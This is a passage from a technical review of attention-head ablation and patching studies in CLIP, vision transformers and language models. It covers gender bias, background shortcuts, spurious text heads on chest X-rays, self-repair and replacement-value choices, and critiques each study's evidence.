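For gender, the two searches return the same heads: those that stand out when CLIP gets occupations wrong are also those that identify gender. The images come from GenderBias-VL, a set of artificially generated pictures of men and women at work in each of 177 occupations. CLIP chooses between the correct occupation and one stereotypically linked to the other gender, such as "pilot" and "flight attendant".

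Yeo and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that this is because the background fills much of the picture, while gender is a property of the person, who takes up less of it. Whatever the reason, patching a gender head in CLIP can't separate the effect of detecting a woman from the effect of associating women with the job, because the same head is the best candidate for both.

They used 25 occupations to choose the heads and measured bias on the other 152. Bias is the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and pictures of women. Each cell below gives it in percentage points, first for the ten most biased occupations and then for all of them.

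| Edit | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 67.7 / 15.2 |
| Ablate gender heads | 43.9 / 10.9 | 43.7 / 10.7 | 59.5 / 12.4 |
| Strengthen occupation heads | 18.2 / 10.7 | 24.8 / 10.3 | 30.3 / 10.6 |
| Both | 10.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 27.4 / 10.1 |
| Both, on random heads | 30.5 / 12.2 | 35.3 / 14.6 | 33.4 / 15.0 |

Treating random heads reduced bias in the ten worst occupations more than ablating the gender heads did, in all three models. This can happen because Yeo and colleagues picked the ten occupations where the intact model had its largest gaps, and almost any disturbance tends to shrink the most extreme gaps. A gap in accuracy also closes when the model becomes equally bad for both groups. For example, if an edit made CLIP label every lawyer, male or female, a legal secretary, the bias for lawyers would be zero.

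The average over all occupations is harder to improve by accident. Random ablation raised it on ViT-L and hardly changed it on ViT-H, while ablating the gender heads lowered it in every model. These reductions are only 2.2 to 5.4 points, but they are better evidence about the heads than the drop from 74.0 to 10.0.

Yeo and colleagues then tested the same heads on FairFace, a dataset of face photographs. They asked CLIP to retrieve faces for texts such as "A photo of a evil person" and measured how far the top 1,000 results leaned towards one gender. This time they only ablated the heads, since there was no class to strengthen. The skew fell from 31.3 to 16.8 on ViT-B, from 30.1 to 26.2 on ViT-L and from 13.3 to 12.0 on ViT-H. If the scores are natural logarithms multiplied by 100, the ViT-B result means the more common gender's share fell from roughly 68% to 59%. Ablating the hand-labelled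 gender heads gave identical scores on ViT-B and ViT-L, so both methods may have chosen much the same heads.

### An audit of gender and age in CLIP

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used a different method to search for gender heads in ViT-L. They took 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations from the FACET benchmark. For each occupation, they averaged each head's output over the photographs and compared the average with text vectors for the occupation and for demographic terms such as "woman" or "elderly". A head became a candidate if its output matched one demographic term clearly better than the others and also had some connection with the occupation.

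Two thresholds define "clearly" and "some". Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations, ablated the heads each one selected, and kept the combination that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge that this is partly circular, because their reported results use the same bias measure and images as the search. Each pair of thresholds determines a set of heads, so their argument that the search chooses thresholds and not heads is weak. They did not run a comparable search for their random sets.

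The search selected four heads in the last three layers. Bias was measured with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the predicted occupations have the same distribution for men and women and 1 when gender and prediction are as closely linked as possible. Ablating the four heads lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average across ten sets, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The effect of the selected heads is small but much larger than the changes from ablating random sets.

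One head, L23H4, accounts for most of it and has a large effect on how CLIP labels photographs of doctors. The table shows the percentages CLIP labelled as doctors and as nurses.

| Heads ablated | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 78.2 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| L23H4 | 26.3 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| All four | 29.6 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

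Of the 179 women in this group, the model labelled 140 as nurses. Ablating L23H4 alone reduced that number to 109 and raised the number labelled correctly from 24 to 47. Like the ViT-L result on Waterbirds, this result measures only the head's direct effect.

The men's figures barely changed, whereas a constant offset towards "doctor" would have moved them too. This may be partly because the edit replaces the head's output with its average. If most people in the photograph collection are men, as among the craftsmen (598 men and 158 women), that average is close to the head's usual output for a man. The edit then changes little for men and makes the head's output for women more like its output for men. This would also fit the 5.4-point fall in accuracy on nurses, if recognising women had helped CLIP label nurses correctly.

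Yasser and colleagues' figures don't quite support their suggestion that gender information passes through a narrow bottleneck just before the output. With all four heads ablated, CLIP still labels 55.3% of the women and 36.7% of the men as nurses, a gap of 18.6 points, down from 38.8. About half of the difference therefore reaches the label by some other path. They also credit L23H4 with 87% of the reduction in bias for doctors, but the separate effects of the four heads add up to more than their joint effect, so the 87% isn't a share of the total reduction.

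The paper shows individual photographs whose labels became correct. But for those, Yasser and colleagues ablated ten heads instead of four, and they picked the pictures from cases where the gap between men and women was widest. The pictures illustrate that ablation can correct a label, but they don't show how often it does.

The strongest support for L23H4 comes from outside the paper, in a search by Yeo and colleagues that ranked it first for gender in ViT-L. Their search used a different rule and generated pictures instead of photographs. The match is evidence only if both groups used the same trained weights, because head numbers are arbitrary between training runs. Both groups' lists of descriptions for the head include "A photo of a woman", which suggests that they used the same weights.

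The procedure worked much less well for age. Ablating the three heads it selected changed Cramér's V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among security guards, where CLIP is right for 89.3% of the young and 44.8% of the old, ablation slightly increased the bias. Only 29 of the guards are old, so one photograph changes the accuracy for that group by 3.4 points. Yasser and colleagues leave open whether many heads share the information about age or whether their method fails to find the right ones.

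L23H4 is also one of the three age heads, and Yeo and colleagues' list for it includes "A photo of a young person". "Gender head" is therefore a convenient shorthand. Averaging the head's output removes whatever information it carries about age and the number of people in the picture, as well as gender.

A donor vector would be more selective. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) describes such an edit, which replaces the output of demographic heads at the class token with either a prototype for a demographic group or zero. Inserting a "man" prototype and then a "woman" prototype while the model processes the same photograph of a doctor would test the effect of gender more directly than inserting an average would.

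### CIGMA

Locate-Then-Correct needs the background of each image, or at least CLIP's prediction of it. *CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) avoids this requirement by hiding parts of the image. It works with large vision-language models and uses only images that the model already classifies correctly.

For each image, an optimiser looks for a small, smooth region that preserves the model's prediction when the image's average colour covers everything else. The 35% of pixels that matter most become the "foreground" and the rest the "background". Let $q$ be the model's probabilities over the classes for the whole image, $q_{-\text{fg}}$ the probabilities with the foreground hidden, and $q_{-\text{bg}}$ those with the background hidden. The information gains are

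$$\text{FIG}=\text{JS}(q,\,q_{-\text{fg}}),\qquad \text{BIG}=\text{JS}(q,\,q_{-\text{bg}})$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2 (about 0.69) when they don't overlap. A large BIG means that hiding the background changes the prediction a lot.

Maliha and Hougen then set each head's weights to zero in turn, let the rest of the model recompute, and measure BIG again. A head's score is the average drop in BIG. They remove the 16 highest-scoring heads together. Unlike the edits to CLIP above, this method captures total effects. But because it scores heads one at a time, two heads that compensate for each other could both score low.

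The abstract of *CIGMA* reports accuracy gains of 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points on three standard image benchmarks and a reduction in background reliance of 79.5% to 88.1%. The second figure refers to the background influence ratio,

$$\text{BIR}=\frac{\text{BIG}}{\text{FIG}+\text{BIG}}$$

averaged over images. This measure is not independent of the search. Maliha and Hougen choose heads because removing them lowers BIG, then report a ratio with BIG in the numerator, using the same kind of masking on the same set of images. Some fall in the ratio would follow from the selection even if the heads had nothing to do with scenery.

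The definition of "foreground" is also a problem, because the optimiser keeps whatever the model's prediction depends on, which may not be the object. If a model recognises a mallard by the lake, the foreground will include part of the lake. A head that carries information about the lake would then affect FIG more than BIG, and the search could miss it. A model that relied entirely on a compact piece of scenery could even score well. Masks drawn by hand around the birds would avoid this problem.

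The accuracy gains are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Maliha and Hougen removed the selected heads from the early, middle and late layers separately. Each removal lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points, and lowered the ratio by 0.015, 0.035 and 0.018. Removing all 16 together supposedly raises accuracy by at least 7.6 points and lowers the ratio to about 0.07, a fall of roughly 0.3 or more based on the reported percentages. An interaction between heads could explain the difference, but it would have to be very large, and Maliha and Hougen don't discuss one in the supplement.

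Figures in Papernotes' second-hand summary of *CIGMA* raise the same doubt. On Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, the summary lists a rise in accuracy from 68.0% to 90.4% in the main experiment and from 79.6% to 82.1% in a test of how many heads to remove. That test used a random 80% of the data. For both starting figures to be right, the intact model would have to score about 22% on the other 20%, which is not credible for a random split. If the summary reports the numbers correctly, the two experiments must have measured accuracy differently.

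Maliha and Hougen show that the ranking of heads is stable across random samples of correctly classified images, with rank correlations averaging at least 0.92. This rules out sampling noise as the source of the ranking, but not bias in the score, which could produce an equally stable ranking.

Worst-group accuracy is a better check on the method because it doesn't involve the masks. On Waterbirds, removing 16 heads from InternVL2-26B raised it from 68.9% to 86.2%, and raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.4% to 84.7%. Maliha and Hougen compare these figures with the intact model and with a pruning method designed for speed, which gained about two points on each. They don't give a result for removing 16 random heads or the accuracies of the separate groups. Without those results, as with the location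 heads in CLIP, we can't tell whether the background had less effect or the boundary between the classes shifted.

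## Heads that attend to irrelevant text but barely affect the output

Removing location heads from CLIP raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by up to 25 points. But removing a head that attends strongly to an irrelevant part of an image can make almost no difference. Joshua Muhumuza and Cornelius Kalenzi report the clearest case in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, an October 2026 preprint about chest X-rays. They conclude that the network holds the same information in many heads, so removing a few changes little. But their results are equally consistent with the classifier never using that information.

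### A head that attends to text on chest X-rays

Hospital software often stamps text on X-rays, such as a patient number or a facility code. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, its code predicts disease, and a classifier can learn the code instead of the signs of disease in the lungs. Muhumuza and Kalenzi wanted to find the part of a vision transformer that implements such a shortcut. They cite a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, who found COVID-19 classifiers that had learned such hospital artefacts.

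They ran a 144-head ViT-Base model, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, on 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. For each head, they recorded how the class token's attention spread over the 196 patches. On the first X-ray they examined, which has "D CLINO" printed in the top-left corner, head L8H10 put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch in that corner. The highest value for any other head was 12.4%, and an even spread would give each patch 0.5%.

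To compare images, Muhumuza and Kalenzi divided the head's mean attention to the nine patches in the top-left corner by its mean attention to the 36 patches in the centre, where the lungs are. The ratio was above 2 in 123 of the 200 X-rays (the "affected images"). It averaged 57.5 in those and 0.77 in the other 77. The two groups' ratios couldn't overlap because they split the images by this ratio, yet Muhumuza and Kalenzi stress the lack of overlap.

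The ratio also exaggerates the effect, because it becomes huge whenever the head gives the lungs almost no attention. In the affected images, each corner patch received 1.64% of the attention on average, or about 15% for all nine, well above the 4.6% they would get if attention were spread evenly. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report 34.6% for the head across all the affected images, but that figure is for the "D CLINO" X-ray alone.

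The attention pattern also appears in other X-rays and other models. L8H10 met the same criterion in 79% of 200 X-rays from a second collection, and similar heads in two other vision transformers met it in 80% and 88% of the original images.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then tested whether the text draws the head's attention. When they covered the corner with uniform grey, the head attended to the corner even more, apparently because the grey block contrasted with its surroundings. They therefore switched to inpainting, which fills a region with texture continued from the pixels around it. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. In those images, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, while in the others it stayed about the same (0.99).

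This is good evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention. It may be contrast rather than text, since the affected images had more local contrast in the corner, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi call L8H10 a "corner-contrast detector". They don't report checking by eye which images have text there.

To measure the effect on diagnoses, the researchers used two public classifiers that others had fine-tuned on X-rays. One assigns one of five labels, such as pneumonia, edema and no finding, and the other only detects pneumonia. The researchers set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and counted how many predicted labels changed.

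| Classifier | Heads zeroed | Changed, affected images | Changed, other images | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers | L8H10 | 6 of 123 (4.9%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.340 |
| Five answers | L8H10, L7H2, L9H3 | 12 of 123 (9.8%) | 9 of 77 (11.7%) | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia only | L8H10 | 1 of 123 (0.8%) | 0 of 77 | 0.435 |

(The counts for three heads follow from the percentages for each group. They add up to 21 changed labels, while the preprint's overall figure of 10.0% implies 20.)

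Zeroing L8H10 did not change more labels among the affected images than among the others, which it should have done if the head passed information about the text on to the diagnosis. Zeroing three heads didn't either. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the text signal is spread over more heads than they found, and they call the circuit "completely invisible to output-level evaluation".

### Redundant or unused

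Text can change a diagnosis through L8H10 only if it attracts the head's attention, the head's output then carries information about it, and the rest of the network lets that output affect the label. The inpainting experiment tests only whether the text attracts attention. What the head adds to the class token is

$$a_h=\sum_i \alpha_i\,W_h x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the attention it receives, and $W_h$ is the head's linear map. An attention map shows only the $\alpha_i$. If $W_h x_i$ is close to zero at the text patch, the head adds almost nothing from that patch, however large the weight. And if $a_h$ is large but has no component along the difference between two diagnoses, it can affect the choice between them only through later layers.

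*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two first-layer heads with equally concentrated attention in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Ablating one had roughly five times the effect of ablating any other head in any layer, while ablating the other had almost none. Some heads that attend to text do affect the output. Removing the typographic heads in CLIP, for example, restored most of the accuracy lost to the added words.

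Muhumuza and Kalenzi consider whether the signal in L8H10 is too weak to matter. They reject this because two interventions, the grey block and the inpainting, had confirmed the signal. But both interventions were done on the model trained on photographs, and they measured attention rather than diagnoses.

The five-answer classifier may not use the text at all. It was trained on CheXpert, and the test images came from a different collection. A stamp like "D CLINO" may never have appeared in CheXpert, in which case the classifier couldn't have learned which disease goes with it, and the stamp would be an irrelevant mark rather than a spurious cue.

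It's also unclear whether L8H10 still attends to the corner in the two classifiers, because Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the head in one set of weights and zeroed the head with the same number in two others. When they fine-tuned every layer of the original model themselves, 121 of the 123 affected images remained affected. But they fine-tuned on only 200 images, which they acknowledge is small by clinical standards.

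They interpret this persistence as a sign that fine-tuning may reinforce the shortcut, since the share of affected images rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. That is a net increase of two images, while the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The head would also persist if its output had no influence on the diagnosis, because its weights would then receive almost no gradient during training.

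The three-head test provides less evidence than it seems to. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose L7H2 and L9H3 because their attention is concentrated, but neither head puts more than 9.4% of its attention on any one patch, and the preprint doesn't show that either attends to text. If these two heads don't carry the text signal, zeroing them along with L8H10 only adds unrelated damage, which would explain why the number of changed labels doubled in both groups of images.

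The head's response to text could still be harmful even though the rates are equal. In the unaffected images, L8H10 attends slightly more to a lung patch than to a corner patch. Zeroing the head might therefore remove information about the lungs in those images and about the text in the affected ones, and each loss could change about 5% of labels.

The counts are also too small to rule out a difference. With 6 changes among 123 images and 4 among 77, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from −7 to +6 percentage points. Even if zeroing the head changed labels twice as often in affected images as in the others, this experiment would probably not detect the difference. The p-value of 0.340 presumably comes from comparing changes in confidence, since a test on label counts this similar would give a value close to 1.

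Muhumuza and Kalenzi don't report whether the ten changed labels became right or wrong, or how many labels change when they zero a head unrelated to text. If zeroing a typical head also changes ten labels, the diagnosis doesn't distinguish L8H10 from an ordinary head.

### How to decide between the two explanations

The most informative experiment would be to run the classifier on each X-ray with and without its text, which directly measures how the text affects the diagnosis. This would need little extra work because the inpainted X-rays already exist. If the margin between the top two diagnoses barely changes, the classifier doesn't use the text, and there is nothing for other heads to encode redundantly. A large change would mean that the text does affect the diagnosis, even though zeroing L8H10 didn't reveal it.

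The edit would have to cover all the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi inpainted only a square in the top-left corner, one sixteenth of the picture, and an X-ray can have text elsewhere. Inpainting a text-free square of the same size would show how much of the change comes from the inpainting itself.

If the text does affect the diagnosis, the inpainted X-ray can serve as the donor image for patching. Suppose removing the text lowers the margin in favour of pneumonia from +0.6 to −0.4, and patching twelve candidate heads together lowers it by 0.9. Those heads account for most of the text's effect. If patching each head alone lowers the margin by about 0.075, each contributes a small share and the shares add up. If patching each alone does nothing, the heads are redundant in a stronger sense, because the others fully compensate for any one of them. The experimenter has to record margins to distinguish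 these cases, since the label stays "pneumonia" after every single-head patch in both.

Starting with a classifier known to use the text would also help. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest fine-tuning one model on X-rays with consistent annotations and another on the same number of X-rays without any. If the annotations predict the disease, using them helps the first model classify its training X-rays, while the second model can't have learned to use them. If editing the text then changed the first model's labels but an ablation didn't, that would be evidence of redundancy.

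### Text detectors in a spectrogram model

Bahador's March 2025 experiment leaves the same two explanations open. Bahador fine-tuned a vision transformer on 100,000 synthetic spectrograms, pictures that plot a signal's frequencies over time. Each contained a chirp, a signal whose frequency changes, and the model had to output the chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency. The pictures also included axis labels, titles and colour bars.

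Bahador used the attention maps to identify heads in the first four layers that each attend to one irrelevant feature. In layer 1, head 1 attends to axis labels, numbers and titles, and head 5 attends to the colour bar. Several other heads attend to edges or corners of the plot. Some heads in layer 4 and layers 6 to 11 attend only to the chirp.

Bahador then zeroed the weights of each head in turn and measured the mean squared error of the predictions. The error rose by 0.11% on average for heads in the first three layers and by 0.34% for heads in layer 6. The task has no label to flip, so the error is the only measure of a head's effect. Both increases are tiny, so no single head in those layers matters much to the predictions.

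Bahador offers two explanations for the small effect of the early heads. Other heads may compensate for their loss, or the early heads may extract features that matter little for the task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The 0.11% is also an average over all the heads in three layers, including those that attend to edges and corners, and the paper gives no separate figure for the text detectors.

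Bahador also left the class token out of the attention maps, although the model computes its three outputs from that token alone. The maps therefore show only which patches exchange information with each other. A head in layer 1 may spread information about a title among the patches, but this affects the output only if later heads pass that information to the class token.

The figures for layer 6 suggest that a head's layer may matter more than what the head attends to. The increases in that layer have a standard deviation of only 0.02%. If this is the spread across the layer's heads, then zeroing head 4, which attends only to the chirp, had about the same effect as zeroing any other head in the layer. In that case, a low figure for an early text detector reflects its layer more than its attention to text.

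Bahador also doesn't report any correlation between the text and the chirp. If every picture has the same axis labels, the labels can't help the model predict where the chirp starts, so zeroing a head that attends to them should make little difference.

### Self-repair in language models

Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the most detailed measurements of this come from language models. Compensation can mean redundancy, where several components carry the same information all along, or self-repair, where later components change what they do once an earlier one is gone.

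McGrath and colleagues found examples of self-repair in a language model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, 15 for each statement. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Several later MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less.

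These experiments removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads, again by inserting outputs from unrelated text, and defined

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where the score is that of the correct next word. For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to that score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Changes elsewhere in the model have then restored 0.3.

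Self-repair was measured in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of ordinary training text, and in several other models on the same kind of text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. So even where self-repair is common, it can't be assumed for a particular input.

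They estimate that possibly 30% of the repair comes from the normalisation step alone. If $S$ is the normalising factor before the removal and $S'$ the factor after it, and everything else stays fixed, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{new score}=\frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{old score}+\Delta\text{direct effect})$$

Removing a head tends to shrink the running total, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the remaining score grows. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, this happened on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, compared with 99% under mean-ablation and 100% under zero-ablation.

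Like the final normalisation in CLIP, this rescaling can change the margin's sign only when the margin is already close to zero, so this part of self-repair almost never keeps a label from changing. A measurement of 60% self-repair in the correct answer's score may therefore overstate how well the model's labels withstand the removal.

Self-repair can happen without a backup copy of the missing information. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model has to repeat a name. It removed three heads that copy the name into the answer and found that two "negative" heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. These heads normally lower the copied name's score, and they lower it less once the copying heads are gone.

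*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further, arguing that such opposition is always present in the intact model. On this account, some of what looks like a response to damage is an offsetting effect that always varies with the strength of the head it opposes. If something similar happened in an X-ray classifier, zeroing a text head could have a small total effect even if no other head carried the text.

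In *Causal Head Gating* (NeurIPS 2025), Nam, Conklin and colleagues looked for redundancy among a language model's attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjusted all the gates together to keep the model's predictions accurate, without changing its weights. They did this once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interferes with the task if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. A head is irrelevant if its gate opens or closes with the pressure.

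The procedure was repeated with ten random seeds for each of four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of heads that counted as helpful, with the range across the four models.

| Task | Helpful with every seed | Helpful with at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 |

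For syntax, hardly any head is indispensable, but most heads belong to some set that is sufficient for the task. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many such sets with little overlap, and that the same head can help or interfere depending on which others are active. The right-hand column probably overstates somewhat how many heads belong to a sufficient set, because a head counts if just one run in ten is favourable. Still, the gap between the columns is far too wide for removing one head to be a reliable test of whether it can do a job.

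### Redundancy in models that process images

A short search found no measurement of self-repair for individual heads in a plain vision transformer, though one may exist. In the nearest CLIP result, ablating a layer of neurons reduced accuracy much less when the rest of the network could recompute. Other studies of image models have compared removing parts separately with removing them together.

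*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* makes this comparison using questions about an object's usual colour, such as the usual colour of a strawberry when the picture shows a blue one. The researchers kept only cases where the model answered correctly and could also name the colour in the picture. They then zeroed the heads that patching had linked to the usual colour and counted how often the answer switched to the colour in the picture.

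| Model | Heads in the group | Answers changed by the group | Answers changed by the best single head | Group's changes that no single head produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% | 85.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL, removing the group of heads changed the answers for 145 of 212 pictures, and for 124 of those, removing any single head was not enough. Removing only the best head would have changed about 20 answers, and an experimenter might have concluded that the heads hardly matter. In PaliGemma, one head accounts for most of the effect. Redundancy therefore differs greatly between models doing the same task, and a small effect from removing one head is not evidence of redundancy without also removing the group.

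The Qwen-VL result can be explained without self-repair. Even when removing a single head left the answer unchanged, it reduced the margin in favour of the remembered colour by 0.2 to 1.7. Many such reductions can together change the answer, as with the grebe's two cue heads. The heads are also in the part of the model that generates the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how redundant an image encoder's heads are.

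The X-ray classifier showed no comparable jump. Patching three heads instead of one raised the share of changed labels from 5% to about 10%, and the share also rose among X-rays whose corners L8H10 didn't attend to. This isn't evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't rule it out, since the three heads may be a small and badly chosen part of the relevant group.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied an image classifier that uses both attention and a second mechanism, Mamba, to move information between patches. They mean-ablated entire blocks, each containing many heads or their Mamba equivalent, and measured accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the smallest model, ablating each of the six attention blocks separately lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and these losses added up to about 3 points. Ablating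 all six together lowered it by 20.6 points, nearly seven times as much. For the six Mamba blocks, the loss from ablating them together was 3.7 times the sum of the separate losses.

To check whether any disturbance of that size would compound in this way, Kousar and Zia shuffled the numbers within each block's change, which kept its size but destroyed its content. Making these shuffled changes to all six attention blocks at once, with the shuffling coordinated between blocks, caused a drop of 7.8 points, about 2.5 times the sum of the drops from changing each block separately. Much of the joint damage from real removal must therefore depend on what the blocks compute. They take this as evidence that the blocks compensate for each other's loss.

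Accuracy losses could also compound without compensation, because reductions in margin that are each too small to change a label can change it together, as in Qwen-VL. The shuffled changes don't rule this out, since they would tend to push the margin in different directions and partly cancel. Measuring margins before and after each removal would distinguish this effect from compensation.

How well removing a component tests its content can depend on the architecture, which is a second reason for caution in studies like Bahador's. In the smallest MambaVision model, a shuffled change to one block reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the block, so the damage mostly reflected how sensitive the network is at that point. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the effects of shuffling and removal differed significantly in seven of the twelve attention layers. Kousar and Zia tested DeiT-Small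 only one layer at a time, so they did not measure its redundancy.

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) examines individual heads in a vision transformer, using a method that turns each head's output into a picture. Ablating a head generally changed the model's output more if its picture closely resembled the input, but ablating some of the heads with close resemblance made little difference. The researchers suggest the Hydra effect as the likely reason. They didn't test this, so it is still unclear whether those heads are redundant or unused, as it is for L8H10.

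In a further experiment, they placed an unrelated image, such as a flower, over a photograph and removed the heads whose pictures resembled the flower, one after another. The output moved steadily back towards the original photograph's output and stayed closer to it than when they removed heads at random. Here the added image did affect the output, and removing a group of heads partly reversed that effect. The same procedure would suit the X-rays, with the stamped text in place of the flower and the margin between diagnoses in place of the similarity between outputs.

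## How the replacement value and the search for heads can create flips

Removing a head that carries a cue can leave the label unchanged if other heads carry the cue too. The label can also change even though the patched head has little to do with the cue, because of the vector the experimenter inserted, the image that supplied it, or the number of heads tried before one worked.

### Zeros, averages, noise and donors

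Suppose CLIP classifies a photograph of a tern in a forest as a landbird, with a margin of −1.05. A background head contributes −1.1 on forest photographs and +0.9 on lake photographs, so it averages −0.1 over a dataset with equal numbers of both. If we count only direct effects, the label after patching depends on which value the experimenter substitutes for the head's contribution.

| Replacement for the head's output | Its score | New margin | Label |
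|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the dataset | −0.1 | −0.05 | landbird |
| Zeros | 0 | +0.05 | waterbird |
| Output for the same tern on a lake | +0.9 | +0.95 | waterbird |
| Output for another forest photograph | −1.1 | −1.05 | landbird |
| Noise with the head's mean and spread | varies | varies | waterbird in 48% of runs |

Replacing the head's output with zeros gives a different label from replacing it with the average only because the head's average score is slightly negative, which has nothing to do with this particular forest. Noise changes the label in almost half of the runs, although it contains no information about any background. The lake donor tests whether the label would differ if the head had responded to a lake. The average tests whether the label depends on how the head's output differs from its usual output, and zeros test whether the label stays the same without any output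 from the head.

Later layers may also respond oddly to inputs they never received in training. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes averages as a partial solution, less likely than zeros to produce such inputs. If a head outputs one vector for forests and another for lakes, the average lies between the two and matches no photograph's output. A donor's output does come from a real photograph, and Heimersheim and Nanda expect donors to disturb a model less than ablation does. But the combination of head outputs may still be new to the network, with one head responding to a lake while the others respond to a forest.

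The most careful measurements of such disturbance come from language models. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" either by adding random noise to its vector or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time to its output on the original sentence, so both methods inserted the same output into different corrupted runs.

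A head counted as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When effects were measured by the probability of the right answer, three of the four heads known to suppress the repeated name counted as important with the swap, and two did with noise. One head that detects repeated names counted as important only with noise. Noise also made another such head appear harmful, although earlier work had found it helpful.

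Zhang and Nanda traced part of the discrepancy to the heads that copy the answer. On normal sentences, those heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap they did the same with the names exchanged, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the suppressing heads recovered all of the lost score difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. The noise apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the name, though Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Obscuring the forest behind a tern with noise could cause the same problem in a vision model, and replacing the forest with a lake is less likely to.

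Comparable tests now exist for vision transformers, though not for single heads. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) examines registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, in models trained without labels. It replaces the registers after every layer from the second onwards with zeros, averages over 5,000 images, noise with matching mean and variance, or the registers of other images in the same batch. It concludes that zeroing overstates how much the models depend on what the registers contain. A network may need something that looks like a normal register without needing the one that belongs to this image, and zeroing can't distinguish the two.

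The fourth row of the table is the equivalent control for the tern. If the head's output from another forest photograph changes the label about as often as its output from a lake photograph, the difference between forest and lake explains little of the change. If zeros change the label but neither donor's output does, the network most likely depends on the head's constant output.

### How the measure affects which heads look important

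A search can miss a head because of the measure it uses. Two heads in GPT-2 Small are known to work against the right answer in the sentences about Mary and John. After a swap, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of the two-standard-deviation threshold, so Zhang and Nanda missed that head when they measured probability. They found both heads when they measured the difference between the two names' scores.

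The same would happen with images. If a forest background has already reduced the probability of "waterbird" to 0.03, another head can lower it only slightly further, even if that head moves the margin by a full point.

A search for important components in a vision transformer can pick out the first layer or the last, depending on the measure used. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) permutes the positions in a model that adds a position vector to each patch, then restores one component at a time from the intact run. Restoring the first layer's MLP recovers 80–83% of the spatial structure lost from the final layer. Little of that structure returns when the last layer's attention is restored, but 97–100% of the lost accuracy does.

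The accuracy result is weaker evidence about where the model processes position than it appears. By the last layer, the intact run has completed nearly all of its computation, and the patch copies in the result. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching in general, since a late component in the donor run has received undamaged input from everything before it. A flip after patching a late head therefore doesn't show that the head itself computed anything about the background, because it may have passed on what earlier layers had already computed.

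Checking the predicted label is also less likely to reveal a broken model in image classification than in text. Heimersheim and Nanda list accuracy among the measures that don't falsely improve when a patch breaks the model. This makes sense for a language model, because a broken one is unlikely to pick the right next word from tens of thousands. But a two-class classifier has to choose a class even if the patch destroys all information about the image. If the remaining constant terms favour "waterbird" by 0.1, such a patch changes every "landbird" label to "waterbird", including the tern's, and so appears to have corrected the tern's label.

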